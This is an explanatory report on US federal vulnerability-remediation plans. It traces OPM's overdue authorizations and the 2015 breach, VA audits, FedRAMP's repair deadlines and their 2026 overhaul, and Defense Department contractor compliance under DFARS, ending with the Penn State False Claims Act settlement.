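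In April 2015 OPM's chief information officer also signed a memorandum extending the 11 systems' old authorizations, and at a hearing on June 16 the House committee heard that all 11 had since received authorization. Eight days later McFarland (2015), OPM's inspector general, corrected this in *Statement of the Honorable Patrick E. McFarland*. OMB still did not count "extended" or "interim" authorizations as valid. More importantly, McFarland said, nobody had completed the comprehensive assessment that an authorization requires. Like re-dating a plan, the extension made the systems appear up to date while the work remained unfinished.

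A shutdown would have been disruptive. OPM's computers processed pensions for retired federal employees, payments to health insurers and background checks, and turning off either support system would have affected many other applications. The inspector general only asked the director to consider a shutdown. But without a realistic threat of one or a penalty for the owner, the people who could have prevented a missed deadline faced few consequences for it.

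### Whether an overdue plan let the intruders in

The inspector general's audit and testimony do not link any overdue plan to a weakness the intruders used. The 2014 audit counts the systems with overdue items but does not describe each one, and it came out before OPM reported the 2015 breaches. Neither Esser nor McFarland explained how the intruders got in.

The strongest candidate is the lack of multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. OMB had required it for all federal systems by the start of fiscal year 2012, and the inspector general had recommended it since that year. By the end of fiscal year 2014, more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required an identity card to reach the network, but none of its 47 major applications required one. Esser told Congress that requiring the card everywhere would do much to protect an agency, because an attacker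 would need more than a stolen username and password.

OPM almost certainly had a plan for this weakness. The recommendation to fix it had been open since 2012, and the auditors had confirmed that the central plan included every recommendation from the 2013 audit. OPM had missed OMB's deadline by about three years, but the audit does not give the completion date in OPM's own plan. GCN reported that OPM used multi-factor login for only a small fraction of its staff, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for workstations unless the two refer to different dates or measures.

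None of this shows that the intruders relied on the gap, or that closing it would have stopped them. McFarland said that some of the breached systems were modern enough for OPM to have encrypted their data, contradicting earlier statements that they were too old. He did not say whether a plan covered encryption, or whether it would have defeated these attackers.

An overdue plan on a breached OPM system would also be weak evidence that the delay led to the breach, because 38 of the agency's 47 systems, about four in five, had one. To show that late repairs cause breaches, a study would have to compare breached systems with similar ones that were not breached, or trace an intrusion to a specific unrepaired weakness. OPM's case does show that known weaknesses stayed open and sensitive systems ran without a current assessment while intruders were already active in its network.

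### Closure checks after the breach

In 2016, OPM tried to catch up on authorizations with what it called a sprint. Auditors later found "significant problems" with the documents staff prepared during the sprint, according to GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Vulnerable* (2017). The program still needed a lot of work to become stable.

US-CERT gave OPM 19 recommendations after the breaches. OPM considered 15 of them complete and was still working on four. In August 2017 GAO judged that only 11 were complete and that the other four OPM had counted needed further improvement. Although these repairs were high-profile, OPM had not validated them to make sure they worked.

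OPM agreed with GAO's recommendation to put expected completion dates in its plans, and GAO confirmed in fiscal year 2018 that it had done so. OPM only partly agreed with a separate recommendation to validate repairs sooner. In August 2019 it showed that it had promptly checked the evidence for one closed recommendation. It had closed 16 others without showing this, and the remaining two were still open. OPM had provided nothing more by March 2020.

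The 16 repairs did not necessarily fail. GAO was asking for evidence of timely checks, and OPM may have made the repairs without checking them promptly. OPM was able to add new dates to its plans fairly quickly, but almost three years after GAO's report it still could not show that it had promptly checked most of the repairs.

### Improvement at Veterans Affairs

The best recent evidence of improvement comes from VA. In the fiscal year 2025 audit, which VA OIG published in July 2026, CliftonLarsonAllen closed both of its recommendations about plans. The firm had recommended that VA write, track and update plans for all known weaknesses, and that it close plans only with adequate support. It said it had not seen these problems that year. VA also reported that it had cut the number of plans more than a year old by 93 percent.

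The firm examined 24 systems at 11 facilities and in VA's cloud, about half as many as the 49 systems and 23 facilities of the year before, so it had fewer chances to find a bad plan. The audit also includes a statement that VA had left certain weaknesses out of its plans. This conflicts with the decision to close the first recommendation, but the statement appears word for word in the previous year's audit and may be a leftover. GAO reviewed the five systems that MITRE had tested, found expired dates in March 2025, and wrote that as of July VA had not yet carried out the recommendation on tracking.

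The 93 percent figure comes from VA, and an old plan can leave the list because staff repaired the weakness, retired the system or accepted the risk. But the auditors, who had disputed VA's claims about its closures a year earlier, no longer found fault with them. That change and the decline in open plans from 2023 to 2024 make real progress likely.

VA's plans had improved, but it still disagreed with its auditors about security and rejected all 19 recommendations in the new audit. Its deputy secretary argued that the audit was a snapshot of a program that VA monitors continuously, and that many of the recommended actions were already complete or under way. The audit firm, CliftonLarsonAllen, answered that several of the safeguards VA cited had not been in place during the audit. VA had also listed plans of action and milestones among the measures it said reduced the risk from unrepaired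 vulnerabilities, but the firm did not always find that such measures directly reduced that risk.

### Why the length of the list can mislead

Auditors do not pick systems at random. CliftonLarsonAllen considers the region, size and complexity of VA's facilities and the importance of their systems. MITRE chose only from VA systems with a moderate or high risk score. Problems may be more common on such systems than on others, though important systems may also get more attention and money. Selection does not affect OPM's 2014 count, which covers all 47 systems.

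The underlying records also have weaknesses. In 2025, OPM's inspector general relied on the agency's data without having time to verify its reliability, though nothing in the audit gave cause to doubt it. GAO reviewed VA's tracking data and interviewed officials, but the repair totals are VA's own. CliftonLarsonAllen's network scans show which vulnerabilities existed on the day of the scan, but not how long they had been there.

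The number of open plans is especially hard to interpret. An agency that tests often and records everything it finds will have a longer list than one that doesn't. If OPM wrote a separate plan for each of its 740 unmet or partly met controls, its list would more than triple with no change in the security of its systems. An agency can also shorten its list by leaving out minor findings or closing plans without checking the repairs.

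A more useful measure would be the share of plans due in a given year that an independent assessor confirmed as closed by their original dates. It would not reward an agency for changing a date or closing a plan prematurely. The audits of VA and OPM do not provide that figure. GAO's account of the 442 findings at VA comes closest, because it follows a fixed group of weaknesses over time, but VA itself reported which repairs it had finished.

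## FedRAMP: repair deadlines for cloud providers and their replacement in 2026

OMB never set a government-wide limit on how long an agency's repairs could take. FedRAMP did set limits for the cloud providers that serve agencies, and outside assessors checked each provider's closed items once a year. FedRAMP could therefore have measured how many repairs providers finished on time, but its guides don't include that figure. In 2026 it abolished plans of action and milestones for providers, saying they had mostly been used to accept weaknesses for long periods.

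OMB created FedRAMP in December 2011 to standardize how agencies check the security of commercial cloud services. A provider implements a baseline set of NIST controls, an outside assessor tests them, and any agency can then reuse the results (DoD OIG, *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements*, 2023). An official at each agency must still authorize the agency's own system that runs on the service. FedRAMP had approved more than 500 services by June 2026, according to committee minutes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the program.

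### One plan entry for every finding

Under FedRAMP's legacy guidance on plans, the provider had to write a matching entry for each risk in the assessor's risk table. An assessor could treat several unauthorized outside services as a single risk if they were equally dangerous, but the provider still had to list them separately because each would probably need a different repair.

The provider had 30 days to fix a critical or high risk, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one. Under the guidance, all three periods started at discovery, whereas the 2021 guide had allowed a later start for moderate findings in the first assessment.

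An agency official who read the plan could demand some of the repairs before signing. FedRAMP would not list a service as approved on its Marketplace, the public catalog of cloud services, while a high risk remained open. To meet this condition, the provider could fix the weakness or add safeguards that reduced the risk.

The guidance did not limit the number of moderate and low risks in the first plan, and most new services probably started with some. The assessment firm Lazarus Alliance reports in *FedRAMP POA&M Benchmarks* (2026) that 11 of its 12 FedRAMP assessments between January 2025 and June 2026 left at least one item for a plan, with a median of about six. Twelve assessments by one firm are a weak basis for an estimate, and they do not show whether the repairs were late.

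### Findings that did not fit the deadlines

Some findings were mistakes, and others had no available fix. FedRAMP had a separate treatment for each situation.

| Treatment | When it applied | Who had to agree | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | A scan reported a flaw that the system did not have | The assessor or the agency's official | Closed, once the assessor had validated it |
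| Risk adjustment | Other safeguards made a flaw less dangerous than its scan rating | The assessor or the agency's official | Open, at the lower rating |
| Operational requirement | A fix would break the system, or the vendor refused to supply one | The assessor or the agency's official | Open, with periodic reassessment |
| Vendor dependency | Another company had not yet released its fix | Nobody | Open, with a monthly check-in |

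An operational requirement was the closest thing to permanent acceptance of a flaw. Suppose Harbor Records relied on an old document viewer that stopped working whenever staff installed its security update. If the flaw posed a moderate risk, the agency's official could agree to leave it in place. FedRAMP would not allow this for a high-risk flaw, so the provider had to make it less dangerous another way.

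Vendor dependencies needed no approval, since a provider cannot release another company's patch. The provider had 30 days to reduce a high risk to moderate with compensating controls, and it had to keep evidence of its contacts with the vendor. After that, the item could stay open for as long as the vendor took. An old entry in a provider's plan could therefore mean neglect, a slow vendor or a decision an official had approved.

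### What happened when repairs ran late

The Joint Authorization Board made the plan's dates a condition of its provisional authorizations. For providers that fell behind, FedRAMP (2023) set out an escalation process in its guide to monitoring their performance:

1. In a detailed finding review, the provider reports the cause of the problem and the remedy.
2. Under a corrective action plan, the provider analyzes the root cause and submits a formal repair plan signed by the system's owner.
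3. The board suspends the authorization until the provider resolves the problem.
4. The board revokes the authorization, and the provider has to apply again as if for the first time.

At the second step, FedRAMP responded to a late plan by requiring another plan. It could also grant an extension to a provider that had made a good-faith effort, or only monitor a provider more closely. An agency could keep using a service after revocation, because each agency's official made that decision separately.

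Numerical thresholds triggered the first two steps. Five or more high-risk items older than 30 days led to a review, and five or more older than 60 days led to a corrective action plan. For moderate items, the threshold was ten items older than 90 days for a review and ten older than 120 days for a plan. A provider with four high-risk items that had been open for a year stayed below both high-risk thresholds, although FedRAMP could still act on other grounds.

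Another threshold could discourage providers from looking for flaws. A provider faced a review if its count of unique vulnerabilities rose by 20 percent or by ten vulnerabilities, whichever was greater. Better scanning could raise the count that much even if the service's security had not changed. The provider could ask for a new baseline. FedRAMP required a corrective action plan from any provider that manipulated scans to avoid the thresholds.

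These thresholds were binding minimums only for services that the board had authorized. For services authorized by individual agencies, FedRAMP's continuous monitoring document, *ConMon Performance Management*, offered the same thresholds as examples from which each agency could choose. One agency could therefore require a corrective action plan for a delay to which another agency did not respond.

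Neither guide gives the number of providers that crossed a threshold, and outsiders could not work it out from the Marketplace. Reviews and corrective action plans appeared in monthly reports to agencies but not in the public listing. Suspensions appeared in the listing, but FedRAMP restored the normal listing with no trace of the problem once the provider resolved it.

Officials who could see the records did not always read them. The Defense Department's inspector general examined five military systems that used three commercial cloud services. All five authorizing officials had failed to review the required documents on the services' risks because they believed that the FedRAMP and Defense Department approvals were enough. A plan does not inform the decision when an official relies on the approval without reading the plan. Five systems are too few to estimate how common this was.

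The DoD inspector general also recommended to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which authorizes cloud services for the department, that providers fix all vulnerabilities or document why the remaining risk to the mission was low. The agency agreed to keep working with the board on this recommendation.

### The Defense Department asks for closed plans

In a December 2023 memorandum, published on January 2, 2024, the Defense Department took a harder line on contractors' use of commercial clouds to store sensitive defense information. As JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors* explains, contractors could use any service on the Marketplace with FedRAMP's moderate authorization without further checks of its controls. Any other service needed proof that its security was equivalent.

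According to *No Longer Cloudy*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the standard for equivalence required a FedRAMP-recognized assessor to find "100%" compliance with the moderate baseline and the provider to close every plan of action resulting from the assessment. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that a Defense Department assessment center would examine the evidence and that an outside assessor would check the service every year.

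An unlisted service therefore had to complete every control, while a listed one could hold the same kind of information with moderate gaps still open. This was probably because an agency official had already weighed the listed service's gaps and authorized it. The equivalency process ended without an agency authorization, so no official had accepted the remaining risk.

The department still wanted the provider's documents to include a plan, even though the provider had to close every item from the assessment. Ignyte, a compliance software company, called the guidance on this point confusing. A closed plan has some use as a record of what the assessor found and how the provider fixed it. But a service that meets every requirement in March may develop a new flaw in April, and requiring 100 percent compliance at assessment does not set a deadline for repairing it.

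### The case against spreadsheet plans

By 2025, FedRAMP's own leadership was moving in the opposite direction. Its director, Pete Waterman, criticized the existing system in an online post called "A POA&M for POA&Ms". Shnider (2025) writes in *The POA&M Problem* that Waterman traced plans to budget planning and to the correction of "material weaknesses", a financial reporting term for deficiencies that could cause a significant misstatement. Shnider was an executive at the assessment firm Coalfire and a member of FedRAMP's advisory committee.

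Plans did begin that way, but OMB's first instructions also covered every known weakness. FedRAMP's long lists were therefore closer to the original practice than this history suggests.

Shnider consulted more than a dozen providers, along with assessors and monitoring specialists. Providers complained of rigid Excel templates, duplicated work and monthly reports of little value. They also objected that deadlines were based on a standard severity score for software flaws, which does not reflect how a particular service uses the software. A flaw on an isolated test server could have the same 30-day deadline as one on a public login page, and staff who worked on the first had less time for the second.

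Members of the advisory committee made similar complaints on August 14, 2025, according to the minutes in GSA's *Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee August 14, 2025 public meeting agenda* (2025). They described plans as an expensive compliance exercise that took time away from repairs. They also said that agencies received outdated information and counts of vulnerabilities, from which they could learn little about a service's overall security. A speaker from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal agency that insures pensions, asked whether vendor dependencies and operational requirements needed continuing repair work or could stay as they were.

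The committee also said that when providers used plans properly, the plans tracked risks consistently, helped to enforce compliance and kept an orderly record of the conditions attached to an authorization. Shnider found that they also led to at least some adherence to repair deadlines.

Neither source quantifies the costs or the benefits, and most of Shnider's evidence came from people who write or assess plans for a living and so had good reason to want less paperwork. But some customers agreed with them. Ralph Jones of the Treasury Department told the committee that agencies should look at trends and at how providers fix problems through larger projects, and pay less attention to individual vulnerabilities.

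The committee wanted to keep plans but separate them from routine monitoring, reserve them for projects that needed more time, and replace static spreadsheets with machine-readable data. Formal recommendations were still to come, but members encouraged Waterman to go ahead with a public proposal.

### The end of provider plans

FedRAMP went further than the committee had suggested. It announced in *What's Changing in 2026* that a list of accepted weaknesses would replace plans, which it said were "mostly used to accept weakness for an extended period of time anyway". FedRAMP published no count to support this claim, but it is plausible because operational requirements and vendor dependencies could stay open indefinitely and agencies had left many of their own plans open for years. If the claim is right, FedRAMP's deadlines and escalation steps had often failed to get weaknesses fixed.

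FedRAMP also argued that the agencies' spreadsheet was the wrong tool for commercial clouds. According to its *Agency Plans of Action and Milestones*, using the spreadsheet created a lot of manual tracking and did not always improve decisions about risk.

Agencies still keep plans for their own actions. An agency may need to change its settings on a cloud service, add a compensating control or accept the risk from a flaw the provider has reported. If Harbor Records decides to leave a flaw in place, its customer might write a plan to encrypt case files before uploading them. That plan covers the customer's work, so the customer should not ask Harbor Records to write it.

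In its new definitions, FedRAMP (2026) counts gaps in controls, weak credentials and wrong settings as vulnerabilities, along with software bugs. A vulnerability is overdue if the provider intends to deal with it but has missed or will miss FedRAMP's time frame. It is accepted if the provider does not intend to fix it fully, or has not fixed or will not fix it within the maximum period. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) sets that period at 192 days from the provider's evaluation.

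### Why the deadline moved to December 2026

FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in late June. It had planned to make the vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. But on June 10, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which issues binding security orders to civilian agencies, released directive 26-04. The directive ranks repairs by whether a flaw is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use it, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it could do.

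Agencies must start following the directive's deadlines by December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026) therefore made its own vulnerability rules mandatory from the same date, in a notice of June 16. It said that the monthly scans most providers used were insufficient, and that CISA had confirmed that providers following the new rules would meet the directive's expectations.

A provider that is not ready can keep its certification (FedRAMP's new name for its approval) until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan. FedRAMP will notify all agencies and revoke the certification if the provider is still not following the rules after that date. The plan is a form of provisional credit, limited to 90 days.

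The penalty may be necessary. By June 2026, fewer than a quarter of approved providers had adopted another new FedRAMP process, which lets them notify agencies of major changes instead of asking permission. According to GSA, Waterman told the advisory committee that possible reasons included that providers had invested in the old process and that agencies kept asking for it. Smaller providers may also be reluctant to refuse a customer that still wants a monthly spreadsheet.

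### How the new deadlines work

A provider first decides whether an attacker could probably exploit each vulnerability and whether data sent from the internet could trigger it. It also rates the likely effect on agencies from N0 (practically none) to N5 (debilitating for more than one agency). A debilitating effect on one agency is N4, and a disruptive effect on one agency is N3. Debilitating effects include a breach of most of the government data in the service.

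Deadlines depend on all three judgments and on the service's certification class. Class C roughly corresponds to the old moderate level. The table gives the Class C deadlines from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), in days from evaluation.

| Effect on agencies | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
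| N5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| N4 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| N3 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| N2 | 48 | 128 | 192 |

Providers get far less time to repair the most dangerous flaws than the 30 days the older rules allowed, but more than 90 days for some flaws that those rules might have rated moderate. N1 flaws have no repair deadline, and the provider handles them as it sees fit during routine operations.

The provider can meet the deadline in the table by reducing the flaw to a lower rating, and then work on the next reduction, so meeting the deadline no longer means the flaw is fixed. The new rules reward quick protective measures, which the older rules recognized mainly through risk adjustments.

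FedRAMP says a provider "should" meet the deadlines in the table, so missing one does not break an absolute requirement. A provider "must" evaluate vulnerabilities, report on them at least monthly and mark those that pass 192 days as accepted. The threat of revocation in March 2027 applies to providers that do not follow the new rules as a whole, and FedRAMP does not tie it to a set number of late repairs.

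### One finding under both systems

Suppose an assessor finds the unread backup logs at Harbor Records, which has a Class C certification, on March 1, 2027. Class C providers should evaluate a vulnerability within five days. Harbor Records decides that the gap is not likely exploitable, because unread logs do not by themselves let anyone in. But an unnoticed intruder could copy most of its one customer's files, so the company rates the gap N4.

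| Date in 2027 | Older rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Harbor Records enters a moderate risk in its plan | Harbor Records records the finding |
| March 6 | No action due | Evaluation due |
| May 9 | No action due | Reduction from N4 to N3 or lower due |
| May 30 | Full repair due | No action due |
| July 12 | Overdue if still open | Reduction below N3 due |
| September 14 | Still overdue if open | Harbor Records must mark the gap as accepted if it remains |

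In April the company encrypts two-thirds of the stored files, so an intruder could read far fewer of them. That lowers the rating to N3 and meets the May deadline, even though the company still has nobody reading the logs. Under the older rules, the same encryption might have justified a lower risk rating, but only if the assessor or the agency's official agreed.

The deadline depends on the company's first rating. If Harbor Records had chosen N3 in March, its first deadline would have been July 12, six weeks later than under the older rules. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgments will count against a provider's certification. Customers can also compare past and current ratings in the monthly reports while the vulnerability remains in the ordinary category.

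A flaw in the service's public upload page would have a much shorter deadline. If a stranger could use it to read most of the customer's files, the older rules would probably have rated it high and allowed 30 days to fix it. Under the new table, Harbor Records should reduce the danger within four days of evaluating the flaw. Until it does, it should treat the flaw as an incident and report it to FedRAMP and its customers, even if nobody has exploited it.

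### Candor and leniency in the accepted list

A list of accepted vulnerabilities can give customers more accurate information than a repair plan. If Harbor Records does not intend to replace its old document viewer, a completion date would mislead the customer, who might wait for a repair instead of restricting which files staff open. Under the new rules, the company must explain why it accepted the flaw and report the flaw's rating and whether attackers could probably reach and exploit it.

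But the definition covers both a decision not to fix something and a failure to fix it in time. Harbor Records would have to use the same label whether it was two weeks from starting its log reviews on September 14 or had abandoned the work in April. The customer could learn which had happened only from the company's explanation, if it was frank enough.

Providers also have to report less about a vulnerability once it is accepted. For an ordinary vulnerability, the provider must report its past ratings, the estimated date of the next reduction and the reason for any delay. For an accepted one, FedRAMP requires the current rating and the explanation, but not past ratings or a future date. Relabeling a vulnerability as accepted removes it from the overdue group, as re-dating a plan does. Relabeling is more open because the customer can see that the vulnerability remains, but the customer can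 no longer hold the provider to a date.

The approval process has become more lenient as well. Under the older rules, the assessor or an agency official had to agree to each operational requirement, and FedRAMP did not allow operational requirements for high risks. Under the new rules, the provider can classify a vulnerability as accepted without anyone else's agreement, and the definition has no upper limit on severity. That classification does not mean the agency has accepted the risk, and an agency official still has to decide whether to keep using the service.

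That decision depends on someone reading the list. FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally review only overdue and accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2, and revisit accepted ones only when they reassess their own risk. A short list of serious items may get more attention than a long spreadsheet did. But the five Defense Department officials skipped required documents because they trusted the approval, and a shorter list might not have changed that.

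Public consequences could give providers another reason to keep the list short. In a request for comment, FedRAMP proposed notifying all agencies after a provider's second failure, publishing a summary of the failures on the Marketplace after the third, and telling agencies after the fourth that revocation was pending. Under the older system, corrective action plans never appeared in the public listing.

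The new system looks stricter about dangerous flaws that attackers can reach and more lenient about slow repairs to less exposed ones. The accepted list is more accurate than a plan whose date nobody expects to meet, but less useful than a plan the provider is carrying out. The system's effect will depend partly on how many serious vulnerabilities enter the list because 192 days have passed. There is no record of that yet, since the rules become mandatory only on December 7, 2026.

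A large project, such as replacing a login system across a whole service, might take a year even with a capable team and a full budget. The advisory committee wanted to keep plans for such projects, with longer schedules. Under the 2026 rules, the provider must classify the weakness as accepted after 192 days, even if the project is on schedule, unless it has fully mitigated the risk by other means. It may include an expected completion date in its report, but FedRAMP does not require one.

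## Defense contractors from 2013 to 2020: when a plan counted as compliance

FedRAMP set fixed repair deadlines for cloud providers, but the Defense Department let contractors set their own deadlines for the networks that held sensitive military information. From 2017 it also accepted a written plan as compliance with the security standard in their contracts, no matter how many requirements the plan left unfinished. In 2020 it banned such plans under a new certification program, but it dropped the ban about a year later.

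### The contract clause and its deadline

The Defense Department adds its own terms to federal contracts through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to protect certain unclassified information on their own systems and to report cyber incidents. This information includes engineering drawings, specifications and source code with a military use. The clause also applies to subcontractors that handle the information.

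The 2013 version of the clause contained a table of controls from NIST's federal catalog. In August 2015 the Department of Defense replaced the table with NIST Special Publication 800-171, a standard of 110 requirements in 14 groups for organizations outside the government. Contractors had to meet it immediately. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *As Deadline for Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance Looms, DOD Acknowledges Industry Gaps* (2017), contractors objected to the time and money this would take. In December 2015 the department gave them until December 31, 2017 to comply. Until then, a contractor had 30 days after winning a contract to tell the department's chief information officer which requirements it had not met.

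In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) regarding the implementation of DFARS Subpart 204.73* (2020), the Department of Defense wrote that a company already following the 2013 clause could meet almost all the additional requirements by changing its policies or reconfiguring its equipment. The exception was multi-factor login, which usually needed new software or hardware. But as the deadline approached, Wiley Rein reported anecdotal evidence that most contractors would miss it.

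### A written plan as implementation

In December 2016 NIST revised the standard in a way that helped these contractors. Under the revision, they had to describe in a system security plan how they met each requirement or intended to meet it. For requirements they had not yet met, they had to write "plans of action", the standard's term for POA&Ms.

Shay Assad, the department's director of procurement policy, applied this to the contract clause in a September 2017 memorandum. He wrote that companies should document implementation by the deadline with a security plan and plans of action describing "how and when" they would meet any remaining requirements. On December 7, Ellen Lord, the undersecretary responsible for acquisition, told a Senate committee that the only requirement for 2017 was to have a security plan, which could be "simple."

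Pillsbury's *Cybersecurity DFARS Reinterpreted* advised the law firm's clients that a contractor with a security plan and a plan of action in place by December 31, 2017, would "technically comply". Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Issues Final Guidance for Assessing Contractor Compliance with NIST SP 800-171* (2018) described the Defense Department's position in the same way. In its 2020 answers, the department wrote that companies new to defense contracting could count as having "implemented" the standard while still working on some of its requirements, provided they identified the missing requirements in a security plan and wrote plans of action for them.

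Pillsbury argued that this did not delay the deadline, because NIST's text already allowed for planned implementation. But the firm also acknowledged that contractors had long understood the deadline to mean adopting all 110 requirements in full. Under a companion clause, 252.204-7008, each bid also stated that the company "will implement" the requirements by the end of 2017. Most readers would take that to mean working safeguards, but the department's interpretation let a contractor meet the commitment with a written plan to put them in place.

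The department did not limit how many requirements a contractor could leave to a plan or set a deadline for finishing them. Asked how long a temporary deficiency could last, officials said there was "no standard duration". A reasonable period depended on the available fixes, their cost, the risk and any temporary protection. This flexibility made sense when a company had to replace a production line to meet a requirement, but it also applied to simple repairs that a company had put off.

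The offices buying the work could impose stricter terms. They could insist that a company meet all 110 requirements at the time of award, or compare bidders' security when choosing a winner. They could also write a company's plan into the contract, so that the company had to follow its own schedule. To help these offices, the Department of Defense's *DoD Guidance for Reviewing System Security Plans and the NIST SP 800-171* (2018) proposed a value for the risk of leaving each requirement unfinished.

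A contractor had to submit its security plan only if the solicitation or contract asked for it. It declared its compliance by signing the contract. The Defense Department would not certify contractors or recognize certifications from outside firms. The Defense Contract Management Agency would verify that a security plan existed, with plans of action where appropriate, but would not test the safeguards against the standard. In a federal agency, an official had to accept a system's remaining risk before the system could run. A defense contractor could count as compliant with dozens of unmet requirements, even if no government official had read its plans.

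### What auditors found on contractor networks

In June 2018 the secretary of defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information. The resulting *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2019) began with a sample of 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defense contracts worth at least $1 million. Auditors dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the company did not hold the relevant information, or it kept the information on government systems. They assessed the other nine and added one contractor from an earlier audit. One of the ten used government equipment, so the auditors tested security on nine contractor networks.

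All nine contractors' contracts contained the clause, and the deadline had passed, but none of the companies required multi-factor login on every workstation when the auditors first examined their networks. Two corrected this during the audit. An administrator at a third said the change would be a financial hardship for a small business, and a fourth had to configure about 200 workstations by hand.

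Most of the companies were also slow to repair known flaws. Two did not scan their networks for vulnerabilities, and six scanned but missed the repair times in their own policies or practices. A July 2018 scan at the company the audit calls Contractor G found 638 vulnerabilities. In September, 432 of them were still open, including 37 critical and 333 high-risk ones. Contractor B had not fixed a flaw even though a solution had been available since 2011.

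The standard required a plan for any vulnerability that a company could not fix promptly, but five of the six slow companies had not written plans for theirs. They gave different explanations:

- Contractor E said its scan results already showed which vulnerabilities were open.
- Contractor F said it had too many to track.
- Contractor G said a comprehensive list would take too much effort to maintain.
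- Contractor H could not explain the omission.
- Contractor B had a process for writing plans but had not used it for the vulnerabilities the auditors found.

Contractor E had a point, since copying thousands of scan results into a second list adds little protection. But a scan does not assign a repair to anyone or set a date for it. A plan would have been most useful for the vulnerabilities at these companies, because their repairs were already overdue by the companies' own standards.

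At Contractor I, a plan accompanied progress. The company had recorded its lack of multi-factor login in a plan and intended to enforce it by April 2019. By February, it reported having installed the software on 95 percent of its workstations. It was also the only one of the nine companies that repaired known vulnerabilities promptly. A well-run company may be more likely both to write plans and to carry them out, so the plan may not have caused the progress.

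The inspector general criticized the department as well as the contractors. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed that two companies fully complied because their security plans described how they would fix their weaknesses. The auditors replied that such a document cannot show whether a control is in place and working. They were right about the security of the networks, but the official's view was close to what Assad and Lord had told contractors in 2017. Because "implementation" could mean either a working safeguard or a planned one, an official could call a company compliant without knowing which it had.

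Other officials doubted that they were allowed to check. The Transportation Command's chief of staff said the clause gave the government no contractual way to assess a company's system until after a cyber incident. Guidance from November 2018 encouraged on-site assessments, but buying offices did not have to follow it. The inspector general recommended that these offices verify compliance before awarding a contract and at least once a year afterward.

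The audit shows that companies could hold sensitive defense information after the deadline without either the required protection or a plan to provide it. The auditors did not choose the companies at random, and nine is too few to estimate how common these failures were among thousands of contractors. They also did not examine whether any of the missing safeguards had led to a theft.

### Posted scores and completion dates

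The department responded with an interim rule that made contractors report how much work remained. It issued the rule on September 29, 2020, according to ATI's *DoD Guidance on Cybersecurity* (2021), and the rule took effect on November 30. A company that had to meet NIST's standard now needed a score no more than three years old in a department database by the time it won a contract. A contractor also had to confirm that its subcontractors had scores on file before hiring them.

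A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. Each unmet requirement lowers the score by five, three or one points, depending on how much harm could result. With few exceptions, a partly finished requirement earns nothing. Suppose Harbor Records took a defense contract in 2021, kept engineering drawings on its office network, and had not met three of the requirements.

| Missing requirement | Points lost | Possible harm |
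|---|---:|---|
| Control the use of removable media, such as USB drives | 5 | Someone copies large amounts of data or brings in malicious software |
| Encrypt sensitive information on mobile devices | 3 | A lost device exposes the information on it, but not the rest of the network |
| Prevent the reuse of user identifiers for a set period | 1 | A new user gains access intended for someone else |

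Harbor Records would post a score of 101. Writing plans for the three gaps would not raise it, so a plan no longer counted as implementation in the score. The company would also have to post the date by which it expected to reach 110, based on its plans. If it expected to finish the three repairs in March, June and December, it would post the December date.

An official could now compare companies and see when each expected to finish. But the database gave each company's total score without a breakdown, so the official could not tell which requirements Harbor Records had missed. A company missing nine one-point requirements would have the same score, although its weaknesses might be less dangerous. The database also listed only a final completion date, without the owners and interim milestones recorded in a full plan.

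The 2020 rule made unfinished work more visible but did not limit it. The department set no passing score for the contract clause, and officials explained that accepting the risk was up to the office that needed the work. The lowest possible score was −203. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery noted that a plan could still cover any number of controls and that the contractor chose the completion date.

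The basic score came from the contractor's own assessment, and the department assigned it only "low" confidence. Department staff could carry out a medium assessment by reviewing the company's security plan, or a high one by examining evidence and watching demonstrations. The rule resolved the doubts about legal authority by requiring contractors to give these assessors access to their facilities, systems and staff. But the department had limited capacity to conduct assessments. The Department of Defense (2024) reported in its CMMC rule that its assessment center had examined 357 organizations up to that point, including the department's major contractors.

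### When a promised date becomes a false claim

The department already had ordinary remedies against a company that broke the security terms of its contract. It could withhold payment, decline to extend the contract, record a poor performance rating or begin termination. If the contract included the company's plan, a missed milestone could itself be a breach.

A posted date could also expose a contractor to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for federal funds. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered.

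Missing a date isn't enough to make the original promise false. If Harbor Records budgets for encryption software, orders it and then waits four months for a late delivery, its estimate was honest but wrong. The company is in a much weaker position if it posts December 31 with no staff or money assigned to the work and no reason to think it will finish, because the date then misrepresents its intentions at the time it wins the contract. The plan and the records behind it are evidence of whether the company meant what it posted.

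The government made this kind of allegation against Pennsylvania State University, which does military research. According to the Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M to Resolve False Claims*, between 2018 and 2023 Penn State did not implement some required controls and did not adequately develop and carry out plans to correct the deficiencies it had found. In October 2024 the university agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle the claims, which involved 15 contracts or subcontracts with the Defense Department or NASA.

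Penn State had disclosed in its submitted scores that certain controls were missing, but the government alleged that it misrepresented when it would implement them and did not pursue plans to do so. O'Melveny's *Latest DOJ FCA Case Signals Further Crackdown on Contractors’ Cybersecurity Measures* called the completion dates a key component of the settlement. The government also alleged that the university had used a cloud provider that did not meet the department's security requirements, so the payment did not resolve only the allegations about dates.

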